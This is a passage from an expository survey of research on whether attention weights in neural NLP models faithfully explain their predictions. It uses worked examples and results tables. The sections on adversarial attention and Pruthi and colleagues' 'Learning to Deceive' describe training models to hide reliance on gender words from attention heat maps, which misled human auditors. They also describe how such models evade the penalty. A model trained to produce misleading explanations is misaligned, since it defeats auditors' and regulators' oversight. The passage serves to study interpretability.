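α₁ + 4α₂ − 2α₃ = 1.3

Two equations leave one of the three weights free. The solutions are α₂ = 0.55 − 0.5α₁ and α₃ = 0.45 − 0.5α₁, where α₁, the weight on "pleasant", can be anything from 0 to 0.9. The probability is 0.79 for all of these solutions.

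For an average IMDB review of 179 words, the same two equations leave 177 weights free. Wiegreffe and Pinter consider it unsurprising that a search with so much freedom, run separately on each text, finds alternative weights. With ten classes, at least 169 weights would still be free. This count gives the number of directions in which the weights can move, but not how far they can move before one becomes negative.

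The sigmoid also gives the search more room. An output of 0.01 corresponds to a weighted sum of about −4.6. With a tolerance of 0.01, the new output can be anything up to 0.02, so any sum below about −3.9 is acceptable. When the model classifies a text with confidence, the search can therefore change the sum a great deal while barely changing the probability. Part of the stability that Jain and Wallace measured may come from the sigmoid's flatness at extreme values rather than from the attention weights.

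### The Diabetes exception

Some outputs did depend on attention. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and the search found only weights fairly close to the original. When it predicted no diabetes, the search easily found very different weights. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are highly reliable signs of the disease, and the predicted probability drops if those words get too little attention.

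A simple calculation reproduces the pattern. Suppose one word in a summary has a position score of 8 and receives 0.6 of the attention, while every other word has a score of −2. The weighted sum is 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 2 = 4, which gives a probability of 0.98. The sum stays at 4 only if the high-scoring word keeps exactly 0.6 of the attention. Only the remaining 0.4 can move, so the divergence can't exceed about 0.28. Shuffling the weights would almost certainly give the 0.6 to another word and lower the probability to about 0.12. If every word in the summary has a score of −2, the sum is −2 for any weights.

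In the negative case, the model gives its output because a telling word is absent. No heat map over the words that are present can show this, so interchangeable weights don't mean that attention has hidden the real reason. In the positive case, the highlighted word is necessary for the output. The same model can therefore pass the test on one text and fail it on another. Jain and Wallace treat the passes as exceptions because they were uncommon across their datasets.

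### Deleting the most attended item

Serrano and Smith (2019) worked on the problem independently at the same time in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, but set a lower standard. They tested only whether a larger weight on a hidden state means that state matters more to the output, not whether the weight on a word shows how important that word is. A model can pass this test even if its encoder has thoroughly mixed information from different words into each hidden state.

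Serrano and Smith trained 24 classifiers on four datasets. Yahoo Answers has ten topics, IMDB (a different collection from Jain and Wallace's) has ten rating levels, and Amazon and Yelp have five each. Half of the models were flat, with one attention layer over all the words. The others were hierarchical, with attention over the words of each sentence and then over the sentences. They trained each design with a recurrent encoder, with a convolutional encoder, and with no encoder. They tested only the last attention layer, so they deleted words in the flat models and whole sentences in the hierarchical ones.

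To delete an item, they set its attention weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1, without running the encoder again. They then checked whether the predicted class changed. They compared deleting the item with the highest attention weight to deleting a random other item. They repeated the test choosing the top item by the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and then by that gradient multiplied by the attention weight. This gradient is different from the gradient with respect to the input. In the three-word review, the gradient ranks the words by their position scores, and the product ranks them by their contributions to the sum.

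The table gives the percentage of texts in which deleting a single item changed the predicted class, for the models with recurrent encoders.

| Model and dataset | Random item | Highest attention | Highest gradient | Highest product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, Yahoo | 1.8 | 9.2 | 9.5 | 10.8 |
| Hierarchical, IMDB | 3.6 | 14.4 | 16.5 | 18.4 |
| Hierarchical, Amazon | 5.4 | 10.3 | 15.1 | 15.0 |
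| Hierarchical, Yelp | 3.4 | 10.4 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Flat, Yahoo | 0.6 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 13.8 |
| Flat, IMDB | 0.2 | 14.6 | 11.0 | 18.5 |
| Flat, Amazon | 1.1 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 11.4 |
| Flat, Yelp | 0.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 | 11.0 |

Attention clearly carries information, since deleting the most attended item changes the predicted class far more often than deleting a random one. Deleting the top item also changes the output by a larger amount in the vast majority of texts, and in the rest, the two items usually have nearly equal weights. But even when the top item's weight is 0.4 higher than the random item's, the two deletions often have almost the same effect on the output.

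Deleting the most attended item left the predicted class unchanged in 85 to 92% of texts. Serrano and Smith found this surprising for the hierarchical models, which usually attend over ten or fewer sentences. They suggest that the evidence is often spread across a text, so any one of several sentences would be enough to classify a question as about sport, for example.

The leave-one-out formula leads to the same conclusion. If all the sentences have the same position score, then zᵢ = z̄ and deleting any one of them has no effect, even one with 90% of the attention. An unchanged class therefore shows that the model could do without the item, but the item may still have supplied most of the sum.

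### Deleting items in order

To deal with redundant evidence, Serrano and Smith deleted items in ranked order, starting with the top item, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking of importance should need few deletions. The ideal comparison would be with the smallest set of items whose removal changes the class, but a text has too many possible sets to test, so they compared the attention ranking with a random order and with rankings by gradient and by the product of gradient and attention weight. Whenever another ranking needs fewer deletions, the items deleted in attention order were not the smallest set.

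If the position score of "pleasant" in the three-word review were 0.2 instead of 1, the sum would be 0.74 and the review would still count as positive. Attention ranks "pleasant" first, but deleting it raises the sum to 2.0, and the class changes only once "superb" is deleted too. The gradient and the product both rank "superb" first, and deleting that word alone lowers the sum to about −0.08, which makes the review negative. Following the attention ranking takes two deletions because it ignores the words' position scores.

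Of the 24 models, 16 had a recurrent or convolutional encoder. In ten of these, Serrano and Smith found that ordering by gradient took fewer deletions than ordering by attention in more than half of the texts. In all 16, the texts where the gradient took fewer deletions outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. Attention often did better than a random order. The product of the gradient and the attention weight usually took slightly fewer deletions than the gradient alone.

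The gradient's lead must come from texts that need several deletions, because in 14 of the 24 models, deleting the item with the highest gradient changed the class less often than deleting the one with the highest attention. For most models, the items deleted under the gradient or product ranking also held less of the total attention than those deleted under the attention ranking, by about 0.25 or more. The rankings therefore differ among items with sizeable weights, not only in the long tail that is a problem for Kendall's tau.

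Whichever ranking they followed, Serrano and Smith often had to delete a large share of the items to change the model's decision. In the flat recurrent models, which attend over up to hundreds of words and give most of them tiny weights, deleting all the heavily weighted words often left the predicted class unchanged. They conclude that in such cases these words were not the reason for the decision, but the evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that the remaining hidden states were sufficient without them. A recurrent encoder can copy the same information to many positions, and the flat models without an encoder needed far fewer deletions. In the models without an encoder, attention also ranked the items about as well as the gradient did, or better.

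The comparison puts attention at a disadvantage in one respect. The gradient ranking puts items that support the predicted class first, but attention weights don't show whether an item supports that class or counts against it. In a review classified as positive, a model may give "overlong" a large weight because it counts against that class. Deleting "overlong" can only make the review look more positive, so a ranking that places it high will need more deletions to change the class. Serrano and Smith recognise that one could instead define importance as influence towards any class, which would suit attention better, but they had no clear way to measure it.

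They also left out texts whose class never changed, even after they deleted every item and replaced the average with a vector of zeros. They doubt the method would work for translation, where the model chooses among so many output words that almost any deletion might change its choice.

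## The reply of 2019 and 2020: baselines, and models trained to attend elsewhere

Jain and Wallace had replaced their networks' attention weights with alternatives that no trained model had produced. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that these experiments therefore could not show that attention fails to explain an output. They accepted the weak correlation between attention and saliency, and they did not claim that attention always explains an output. They proposed four tests that a researcher can run on a particular model and dataset.

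### Two objections to replacing the weights

The first objection is that attention weights come from a part of the network that was trained together with the rest. People treat a heat map as an explanation because the model learned to attend to those words. Inserting other numbers by hand bypasses the learned part, so the result is weak evidence of what that part does. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore ask for a stronger counterexample, a single set of parameters that produces different attention from the original model on every text but nearly the same outputs. Bibal and colleagues cite later support from Ju and colleagues (2021), who wrote that a model with manipulated weights "cannot even be regarded as a trained model".

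The second objection is that attention may be one of several explanations of an output, so a different heat map doesn't make the original false. The strength of this objection depends on whether an explanation has to be plausible or faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that if it only has to be plausible, rival explanations don't count against it, and only a study with people can test it. If it has to be faithful, they accept that rivals matter. When a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, attention does not reveal how the model gets from input to output. The dispute about faithfulness therefore depends on whether a trained model, rather than a search, can produce such weights.

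Jain published a reply, which he and Wiegreffe recounted in their 2023 talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* He agreed that researchers should study the attention mechanism rather than a single heat map, but asked why papers then print heat maps for a handful of examples. He also agreed that an output can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention shows which of them the model used. Attention does show this for hidden states. In the negative film review from the earlier experiments, the hidden state at "waste" made up most of the model's average, and the state at "was" contributed little. But this doesn't establish how much of the state at "waste" came from the word "waste".

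### Can the model do without attention?

In their conference talk, Wiegreffe and Pinter set three requirements for attention to count as a faithful explanation. The model should need attention to perform well, the weights should be hard to manipulate, and they should remain useful outside the model that learned them.

To test whether the models needed attention, they retrained each one with uniform attention, fixing the weight of every hidden state at 1/n in a text of n words. They used six of Jain and Wallace's two-class datasets and the same kind of model, a bidirectional LSTM with one attention layer. The table gives F1 scores for the positive class. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's positive predictions that are correct and R is the share of positive texts that the model labels positive.

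| Dataset | Learned attention | Uniform attention | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

On 20 Newsgroups, learned attention helps the model classify about three more of the 334 test articles correctly. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They dropped both news datasets from their other tests but kept SST as a borderline case.

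A model can do without learned attention because it can learn position scores that account for each word's importance before the attention layer. In the three-word review "pleasant, superb, overlong", the words contributed 0.7, 0.8 and −0.2 to a sum of 1.3. With a weight of 1/3 on each word, position scores of 2.1, 2.4 and −0.6 give the same contributions.

This baseline weakens part of the earlier case against attention, because the weakest correlation between attention and gradients came from the BiLSTM on 20 Newsgroups, where the model gains almost nothing from attention. But the baseline compares two separately trained models, and a model with learned attention may depend on its weights even if another model could do as well without them. The baseline is therefore better for identifying datasets that are a poor basis for general conclusions than for judging whether a particular heat map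 is faithful.

### Variation between training runs

Jain and Wallace reported how much their alternative weights differed from the originals, but not how much attention normally differs between two models trained the same way. Wiegreffe and Pinter measured this by training eight models from different random initial values and comparing their attention on the same texts.

On SST, the attention changed surprisingly little from one training run to another. On Diabetes, retraining alone changed it a great deal for patients without the disease, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace's search found for those patients less impressive. This variation fits the earlier explanation that predictions for these patients rest on the absence of telling words.

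The same variation can also count against attention. If the highlighted words depend on the random numbers used at the start of training, a user shouldn't take them as facts about the patient. They could still be facts about the model, because two models may reach the same prediction in different ways, and each heat map may be faithful to its own model. The test can't show whether the heat maps differ for this reason or because they are unfaithful.

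Stable attention does not prove faithfulness either. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) describes a fake-speech detector whose attention maps were numerically stable in both test conditions. Attention correlated with the measured effect of interventions on the model in one condition (0.62), but the correlation in the other was −0.28 and not statistically significant. In that second condition, the model consistently attended to one source of information, even though removing that source lowered its error rate.

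### Learned weights as a guide for a simpler model

Wiegreffe and Pinter next tested whether the attention weights would be useful to a model that processes each word separately. They replaced the LSTM with a small layer that does this, as in Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder. They fixed the attention weights for each text in advance, for both training and testing, so the model could learn how to use the weighted words but could not change the weights.

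They compared four sets of weights: uniform weights, weights the simple model learned itself, weights from the ordinary LSTM, and weights from an adversarial LSTM trained to attend elsewhere. The table again gives F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
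| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better on all four datasets with the ordinary LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. With the LSTM's weights, it also did better than the LSTM with uniform attention, though only barely on SST, and it matched the full LSTM on IMDB. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that attention weights are not arbitrary and contain some measure of word importance that doesn't depend on one model.

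On SST and IMDB, the adversarial weights did much worse than even uniform attention. Both test sets are almost evenly balanced, so a model that called every review positive would have an F1 of about 0.67. The simple model with adversarial weights scored below this on SST and only slightly above it on IMDB. The exception is Anemia, where the adversarial weights scored closer to the ordinary ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that an adversary has less freedom to change the weights when a text has a few highly indicative words.

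The ordinary LSTM's weights clearly point to informative words. Some of their value may come from context that only the LSTM processes, not the simple model. For instance, in "not good at all", an LSTM could put its attention on "not", making the simple model less likely to classify "good" as positive.

The adversary's failure is harder to interpret. An adversarial LSTM can copy the content of "superb" into the hidden state at "and", and then attend to "and". Its weights correctly show which hidden state it used, but they are useless to a model that receives only the word "and" at that position. Doing badly on this test therefore shows that a heat map over words would mislead, which is a serious fault, but not that the weights misrepresent how the adversary combined its hidden states.

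### A whole model trained to attend differently

The adversary is Wiegreffe and Pinter's answer to their own demand for a trained counterexample. They begin with an ordinary model, the base model, with outputs ŷ and attention weights α. They then train a second model, with outputs ŷ′ and weights α′, to minimise

loss = TVD(ŷ′, ŷ) − λ KL(α′‖α)

summed over the training texts. The first term penalises outputs that differ from the base model's, and the second rewards attention that differs from it. The number λ sets the balance between the two. The loss does not contain the correct labels, so the second model learns the task only by imitating the first.

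This training has to find one set of parameters that works for all texts, whereas the earlier search could choose new attention weights for each one. For each dataset, the table shows the most accurate adversary whose attention had an average Jensen-Shannon divergence above 0.4 from the base model's (the maximum is 0.69). The last column gives the output distance for an imitator trained with λ = 0, so its training did not reward attention that differed from the base model's.

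| Dataset | F1, base model | F1, adversary | Divergence of attention | Distance between outputs | Distance with λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.481 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.514 | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.011 |

On every dataset, the adversary classified texts about as well as the base model, and its outputs differed only slightly. On Diabetes, SST and IMDB, an imitator with unconstrained attention differed from the base model almost as much, so most of the difference didn't come from moving the attention. On IMDB, moving the attention added only 0.003 to the distance between outputs. On Anemia, it roughly doubled the distance, from 0.008 to 0.017.

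Wiegreffe and Pinter also varied λ and plotted the distance between outputs against the divergence of attention. Most of the curves were convex, so attention could change a lot before the outputs changed much. They accept that this supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. But Jain and Wallace's search moved attention further than any trained model did, with less change in the output, and Wiegreffe and Pinter call the earlier result "a considerable exaggeration". In one positive IMDB review, beginning "brilliant and moving performances", the search put all the attention on a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still gave several words weights above 0.1.

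How much the search exaggerated depends on the dataset. On IMDB, an adversary with a divergence of 0.691, practically the maximum, still had an F1 of 0.888, which is better than uniform attention. Its outputs differed from the base model's by 0.038 on average. On Diabetes, F1 fell to 0.645 at maximum divergence, well below the 0.706 of uniform attention. Outputs moved by only 0.067 on average, but only a fifth of the test patients have diabetes, so the average can hide large changes in their predictions. For those patients alone, the curve was nearly concave, so the outputs began to change as soon as the attention did. The objection to Jain and Wallace's search is therefore strongest on Diabetes, which they had already treated as an exception.

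In their 2023 talk, Jain and Wiegreffe acknowledge a second reading of the curves, in which the differences in output are small throughout and the variation between random seeds is large. On that reading, even the steeper curves don't support using attention as a faithful explanation.

The divergence between two sets of weights may overstate how differently two models use their input, because it counts attention that moves between hidden states with nearly the same content. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) separates an "efficient" part of attention from the rest and compares that part in the original and adversarial weights. When the adversarial weights produced predictions close to the original ones, the efficient parts were also close. This is reassuring about what the model computes, but a heat map shows users all the weights, not just the efficient part.

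Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, tested whether an adversarially trained model attends to informative hidden states. They ranked the hidden states in each text by attention weight and estimated the mutual information between the states at each rank and the model's output (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other). For a bidirectional LSTM with the kind of attention Bahdanau and colleagues introduced, the most attended states tended to be the most informative, both before and after adversarial training.

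Wen and colleagues see this as encouraging for attention as an explanation. But a model computes its output from a weighted average of hidden states, so the states with the largest weights should usually be informative about that output. The result is also consistent with an adversary moving information to the positions it attends to. Its attention could then be a reasonable guide to its hidden states but not to the input words.

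Wiegreffe and Pinter say they confirmed Jain and Wallace's suspicion that adversarial attention weights exist for LSTMs on some classification tasks. They write that this should make anyone cautious who looks to attention for the one true, faithful explanation of a model. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), written for a general audience, they add that such weights are not necessarily as common as others had claimed, and that how well attention works as an explanation depends on the task and dataset.

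### Hiding the words a model uses

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained their adversary to attend differently from an existing model. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, instead trained models to avoid attending to particular words that help with the task. They had in mind a company that offers attention heat maps as evidence when it has to show a regulator that its hiring model ignores gender.

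They choose a set of "impermissible" words, such as "she" and "Mr.", and add a penalty to the usual loss:

penalty = −λ log(1 − A)

Here A is the total attention on the impermissible words. The penalty is 0.01λ when A is 0.01, 0.69λ when A is 0.5, and 4.6λ when A is 0.99. It doesn't discourage the model from using the words, as long as the model doesn't attend to them.

Pruthi and colleagues built four classification tasks in which the impermissible words are useful. In the first, a model reads a short biography and decides whether the person is a surgeon or another kind of physician. Most of the surgeons in the data were men, and the researchers removed most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons to make gender a stronger clue. In the second, the model identifies a person's gender from a biography, and the researchers used the biography's pronouns to assign the label. In the third,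 the model classifies the sentiment of a film review that is followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and the whole review is impermissible. In the fourth, the model predicts from a reference letter whether a student was admitted, and the student's rank and percentile are impermissible.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of models with a bidirectional LSTM, with the percentage of attention on the impermissible words in brackets.

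| Task | Words removed | Ordinary training | Penalty, λ = 0.1 | Penalty, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | 93.3 | 96.4 (50.3) | 96.4 (0.08) | 96.7 (under 0.01) |
| Gender | 63.3 | 100 (96.8) | 100 (under 0.000001) | 100 (under 0.000001) |
| Review with added sentence | 49.1 | 76.9 (77.7) | 60.6 (0.04) | 61.0 (0.07) |
| Reference letters | 74.7 | 77.5 (4.9) | 76.9 (3.9) | 74.2 (under 0.01) |

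On the first two tasks, the penalty removed almost all the attention from the impermissible words without reducing accuracy. Habacker et al. (2021), in *[Re] Reproducing Learning to Deceive With Attention-Based Explanations*, infer that the model must still be using those words, because accuracy falls when they are deleted.

Pruthi and colleagues call the film reviews the only exception, and suggest that the LSTM was too small to learn both things at once. A larger transformer kept over 90% accuracy on the reviews. But the LSTM did not clearly succeed on the reference letters either. The weaker penalty hardly changed the attention, and the stronger one reduced accuracy to about the level of a model that never saw the rank and percentile.

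Pruthi and colleagues also took the versions from each training run that were within 2% of the original accuracy and picked the one that attended least to the impermissible words. The table is therefore not a fair estimate of how much the penalty typically reduces accuracy. But it does show that accurate models with misleading attention exist, and a dishonest company would need only one such model to deceive people.

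### Translation with attention on the wrong words

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested only classifiers, but Pruthi and colleagues also applied their penalty to encoder-decoders. In three artificial tasks, the model had to copy a sequence, reverse it, or swap each pair of neighbouring words. In a fourth task, it translated image captions from English to German. At each step, the impermissible word was the input word that the output word came from. For translation, they found this word with fast-align, the alignment program that Koehn and Knowles had used.

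The table gives accuracy in percent for the artificial tasks and BLEU for translation, averaged over five runs. The bracketed figures are again the percentage of attention on the impermissible words.

| Task | Ordinary attention | Penalty, λ = 0.1 | Penalty, λ = 1 | Uniform attention | No attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap pairs | 100.0 (94.5) | 99.9 (24.4) | 99.8 (0.03) | 97.8 (5.2) | 96.4 |
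| Copy | 99.9 (98.8) | 100.0 (27.3) | 92.9 (0.02) | 93.8 (5.2) | 84.1 |
| Reverse | 100.0 (94.1) | 100 (27.6) | 99.8 (0.01) | 88.1 (4.7) | 84.1 |
| Translation | 24.4 (20.6) | 23.7 (7.0) | 20.6 (1.1) | 18.5 (5.9) | 14.9 |

A model can reverse a sequence almost perfectly while giving the correct word only 0.01% of its attention. Translation suffered more when attention was moved away from the aligned words. The weaker penalty cut attention on those words by two-thirds and lowered the score by 0.7 BLEU, and the stronger penalty lowered it by 3.8. The translation models trained to attend elsewhere still did better than models with uniform attention or no attention, so attention must help translation in some way other than by aligning words.

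### How the models get round the penalty

Pruthi and colleagues identified two ways in which a model can use a word without attending to it. One is that a recurrent encoder can copy the word's content into neighbouring hidden states before the attention layer. To test this, they set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero in the LSTM trained on the gender task. It still classified more than 99% of the biographies correctly. When they did the same to a model without an encoder, which cannot pass information between words, its accuracy fell to about 50%.

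During training, the model without an encoder made the impermissible words' embeddings much longer, which compensates for their small weights. In the three-word review, "superb" has a weight of 0.2 and a position score of 4, so it contributes 0.8. If its weight fell to 0.01, it would need a position score of 80 to contribute the same amount. On the gender task, under the stronger penalty, this model gave the pronouns only 0.8% of its attention and was still 99.2% accurate.

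In the encoder-decoders, the workaround depended on the random initial values. Some models attended one or two positions away from the correct word. Koehn and Knowles had found a similar shift of one word in a German–English model trained without any penalty. Other models put all their attention on the first hidden state. This made them similar to models without attention, yet they performed better. In preliminary experiments, a few outperformed the models without attention even when Pruthi and colleagues switched attention off after training. Attention seems to have helped these models learn, although they no longer needed it to produce their outputs.

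### What people concluded from the heat maps

Pruthi and colleagues tested whether such heat maps deceive people by showing three graduate students biographies with the model's attention highlighted, along with its prediction. Each student saw 50 examples from an ordinary model, 50 from an adversary trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, and 50 from a model trained with the new penalty. All three models relied on gender words to reach about 96% accuracy.

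The students thought that gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the other two models' predictions. They also rated, from 1 to 4, how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions. The ordinary heat maps scored 3.00, those from the penalty 2.67, and those from Wiegreffe and Pinter's method 1.00.

Pruthi and colleagues attribute the last score to the loss. The Kullback-Leibler term gives the largest reward for attending to a word that the base model almost ignored, so in most examples nearly all the attention went to one uninformative word, producing a heat map nobody would believe. The penalty only moves attention off the gender words, so the model can still attend to "medicine" or "surgery", which look like good reasons and are predictive.

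Three students are a very small sample, though they agreed almost perfectly. The study also doesn't establish how many predictions depended on gender. The LSTM was 93.3% accurate without gender words, so it could have made most of its predictions from the rest of the text. The students were wrong about the model as a whole, but they may have been right about some of the biographies. Their mistake about the model would still matter in an audit, because a regulator wants to know whether the model uses gender at all.

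### Low loss does not determine attention

These experiments leave a puzzle about ordinary models. In a simple classifier, the output depends on attention only through the sum of αᵢzᵢ, where αᵢ is a word's weight and zᵢ its position score. Take any other set of positive weights βᵢ, and let the position scores be

zᵢ′ = αᵢzᵢ/βᵢ

Then βᵢzᵢ′ = αᵢzᵢ for every word, so the output and the loss are unchanged. For a single text, any heat map without zeros is compatible with any output. A real network has to use the same parameters for every text, so training can't set its position scores this freely. The trained adversaries show that there is often enough freedom anyway, because training can lengthen embeddings or move information between hidden states.

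Moving attention far enough made the models worse on the Diabetes and translation tasks. But on IMDB and the biographies, models that attend to very different words do equally well, so the loss is no basis for preferring the one with the sensible heat map.

Ordinary training nevertheless tends to produce sensible heat maps. Wiegreffe and Pinter's imitators with λ = 0 were trained only to match the base model's outputs, so they could have attended anywhere that allowed this. Their attention was still close to the base model's, with an average divergence of 0.043 on IMDB and at most 0.098 on the other datasets. If an imitator started from the same random values as its base model, that would explain some of the similarity, but attention on SST also stayed similar across different random starting values. Researchers had to add a term to the loss to make a model attend elsewhere.

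Snell and colleagues start from this contrast. Since accurate models can attend to irrelevant words, accuracy can't explain why standard models usually attend to salient ones. They conclude that the explanation has to come from how models learn attention through gradient descent.

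## When attention agrees with saliency: the task and the encoder, 2019 to 2021

In Jain and Wallace's experiments, the correlation between attention and gradients ranged from about 0.1 to 0.84, depending on the dataset and the encoder. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers traced much of this variation to the task a model learns and to how much its encoder mixes information from different words. They often measured how much the output changes when the attention weights change, rather than how well attention correlates with saliency. These measures can disagree because attention weights apply to hidden states, while saliency is computed for the input words.

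### Altering attention in three kinds of task

The case against attention as an explanation relied mainly on text classifiers. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) suspected that it would not hold for other tasks. They trained recurrent models on single texts, on pairs of texts (such as a story and a question about it) and on English–German translation. They then replaced the learned attention weights with uniform or random ones, or shuffled them.

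They kept the attention weights uniform throughout training and testing, as in Wiegreffe and Pinter's baseline. Separately, they made the weights uniform only at test time, which shows how much a trained model depends on the weights it learned. The table covers models with the kind of attention Bahdanau and colleagues introduced. It gives BLEU for the two translation datasets and percent accuracy for the others.

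| Dataset | Learned weights | Uniform throughout | Uniform at test time | Shuffled at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 81.7 |
| IMDB | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| AG News | 96.4 | 96.3 | 95.7 | 95.5 |
| Yelp | 66.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |
| SNLI (pairs) | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 | 34.7 |
| MultiNLI (pairs) | 61.1 | 34.5 | 32.4 | 33.5 |
| CNN (pairs) | 63.4 | 32.6 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
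| bAbI, one fact (pairs) | 96.1 | 51.7 | 32.7 | 28.3 |
| Image captions (translation) | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| News Commentary (translation) | 12.6 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

When attention weights were uniform in both training and testing, models lost about half their score on tasks with pairs of texts and on translation. On single texts they lost about 0.6% of their score on average (Vashishth and colleagues write 0.1%, which doesn't match their own results). But the trained IMDB and Yelp models lost more than six points when the weights were changed only at test time, so they depended on attention to some extent.

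### Attention over one text as a gate

Vashishth and colleagues explain the difference by comparing attention to a gate. Like the gates in an LSTM, a gate in this sense multiplies a signal by a number that the network computes from the same signal:

output = f(x) × σ(g(x))

A classifier with attention over a single text works much like a gating unit. It multiplies each hidden state hᵢ by a weight whose score depends only on hᵢ, although softmax then divides by a total over all positions. The comparison fails for tasks with two texts, where the score also depends on the second text, and for translation, where it also depends on the decoder state. "Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks" (2019) concludes that weights over a single text "cannot be interpreted as attention" and don't reflect the reasoning behind a prediction.

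The comparison does identify a real difference. With a single text, the encoder can adjust the position scores to make up for uniform attention, but it cannot do this if it reads a story before the model has seen the question. If the story is "Mary is in the kitchen. John is in the garden," the hidden states are the same whether the question is about Mary or John, and only the attention weights can differ.

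But the conclusion about reasoning doesn't follow. If a gate is nearly closed, the hidden state it controls contributed little to the output, which is informative whether or not we call the gate attention. Jain and Wallace's diabetes classifier also reads a single text, yet its positive predictions depended heavily on the weights.

The drop in accuracy on text pairs is also partly a result of the model's design. In the equations that Vashishth and colleagues give, the second text reaches the classifier only through the attention weights. With uniform weights, the SNLI model has no access to the sentence it must judge, and its accuracy falls to 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would achieve. This shows that the weights carry information the model needs, but not that the largest weight marks the most important word. A model that also passed the second text directly to the classifier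 might lose much less accuracy.

Vashishth and colleagues write that attention correlates with measures of importance in translation and in tasks with pairs of texts. Much as Serrano and Smith had done, they compared the effect of removing the most attended hidden state with that of removing a random one. The difference was small for tasks with a single text and substantial for the others. But Jain and Wallace, who compared attention with gradients for the input words, found no higher correlations for pairs. With the BiLSTM, tau was between 0.17 and 0.42 on the five datasets with two texts, and between 0.35 and 0.47 on six of the seven with one. So the task strongly affects how much the output depends on attention, but it doesn't by itself bring attention closer to input saliency.

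Vashishth and colleagues also asked annotators whether the three most attended words in a text were relevant to the prediction. On IMDB, they said yes for 84% of texts with the original weights and 12% with shuffled weights, but shuffling reduced accuracy only from 91% to 84%. On a bAbI task, shuffling reduced the share of texts with relevant words from 98.5% to 22% and accuracy from 98% to 24%. The original weights looked plausible in both models, but only the bAbI model needed them to answer correctly.

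### Function words and content words in translation

A translation model relies on attention more for some output words than for others. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this one output word at a time with a German-to-English LSTM. At each step they replaced the attention weights and checked whether the model still produced the same word. They then restored the original weights so a changed word could not affect the rest of the sentence.

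They separated content words from function words, such as "the" and "of". Function words, which here included punctuation and the end-of-sentence marker, made up 68% of the output. The table gives the percentage of words that stayed the same.

| Replacement | Function words | Content words |
|---|---|---|
| Weights shuffled so that another position has the most | 33 | 6 |
| Uniform weights | 53 | 11 |
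| Largest weight removed | 52 | 15 |
| At least one of the three replacements above | 68 | 21 |
| All weights set to zero | 9 | 0 |
| All the weight on the last hidden state | 20 | 2 |
| All the weight on the most attended hidden state | 71 | 83 |
| Largest weight kept, the rest spread evenly | 86 | 86 |

For about half of all output words, at least one of the first three replacements for the attention weights left the word unchanged. Moradi and colleagues note that the true share must be higher, because they tried only three replacements, and conclude that attention weights alone can't reliably explain a translation model's decisions. Vashishth and colleagues found that shuffling attention damaged translation much more, probably because they altered it at every step and the decoder had to continue from its own mistakes.

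The results suggest that attention is a better explanation for content words. The most attended hidden state alone was enough to produce 83% of them, and removing it changed 85%, as expected if that state supplied the word. The results also fit Ghader and Monz's finding that attention matches human word alignments more closely for nouns than for particles.

Function words depend more on what the decoder has already written. In 94% of cases, the model still ended the sentence at the same point with at least one of the replacements, and Moradi and colleagues advise against using attention to find out why a translation stops too early. The content words that most often stayed the same were "bit", "course" and "thank", which often belong to fixed phrases such as "of course". But the decoder can't write function words from its own output alone, since the only function words it still produced correctly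 with all the weights at zero were commas.

In one of their examples, the model writes "accessible" while attending to the German word "verfügbar", which means the same. They moved the attention to "alle" ("everyone"), and the model still wrote "accessible". The two heat maps may not contradict each other, because "alle" comes directly before "verfügbar" in the sentence, and a bidirectional encoder could have copied the content of "verfügbar" into the neighbouring hidden state.

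### How an LSTM spreads a word's information

An LSTM carries a word's content forward in its memory. If the forget gate stays at 0.9, 59% of the memory's content at one word remains five words later, and 12% remains after twenty. In one artificial task, information moves all the way to the last position.

A simplified calculation shows how this affects a heat map. Let mⱼᵢ be the share of hidden state j that comes from word i, with the shares in each hidden state summing to 1. The share of word i in the context vector is then

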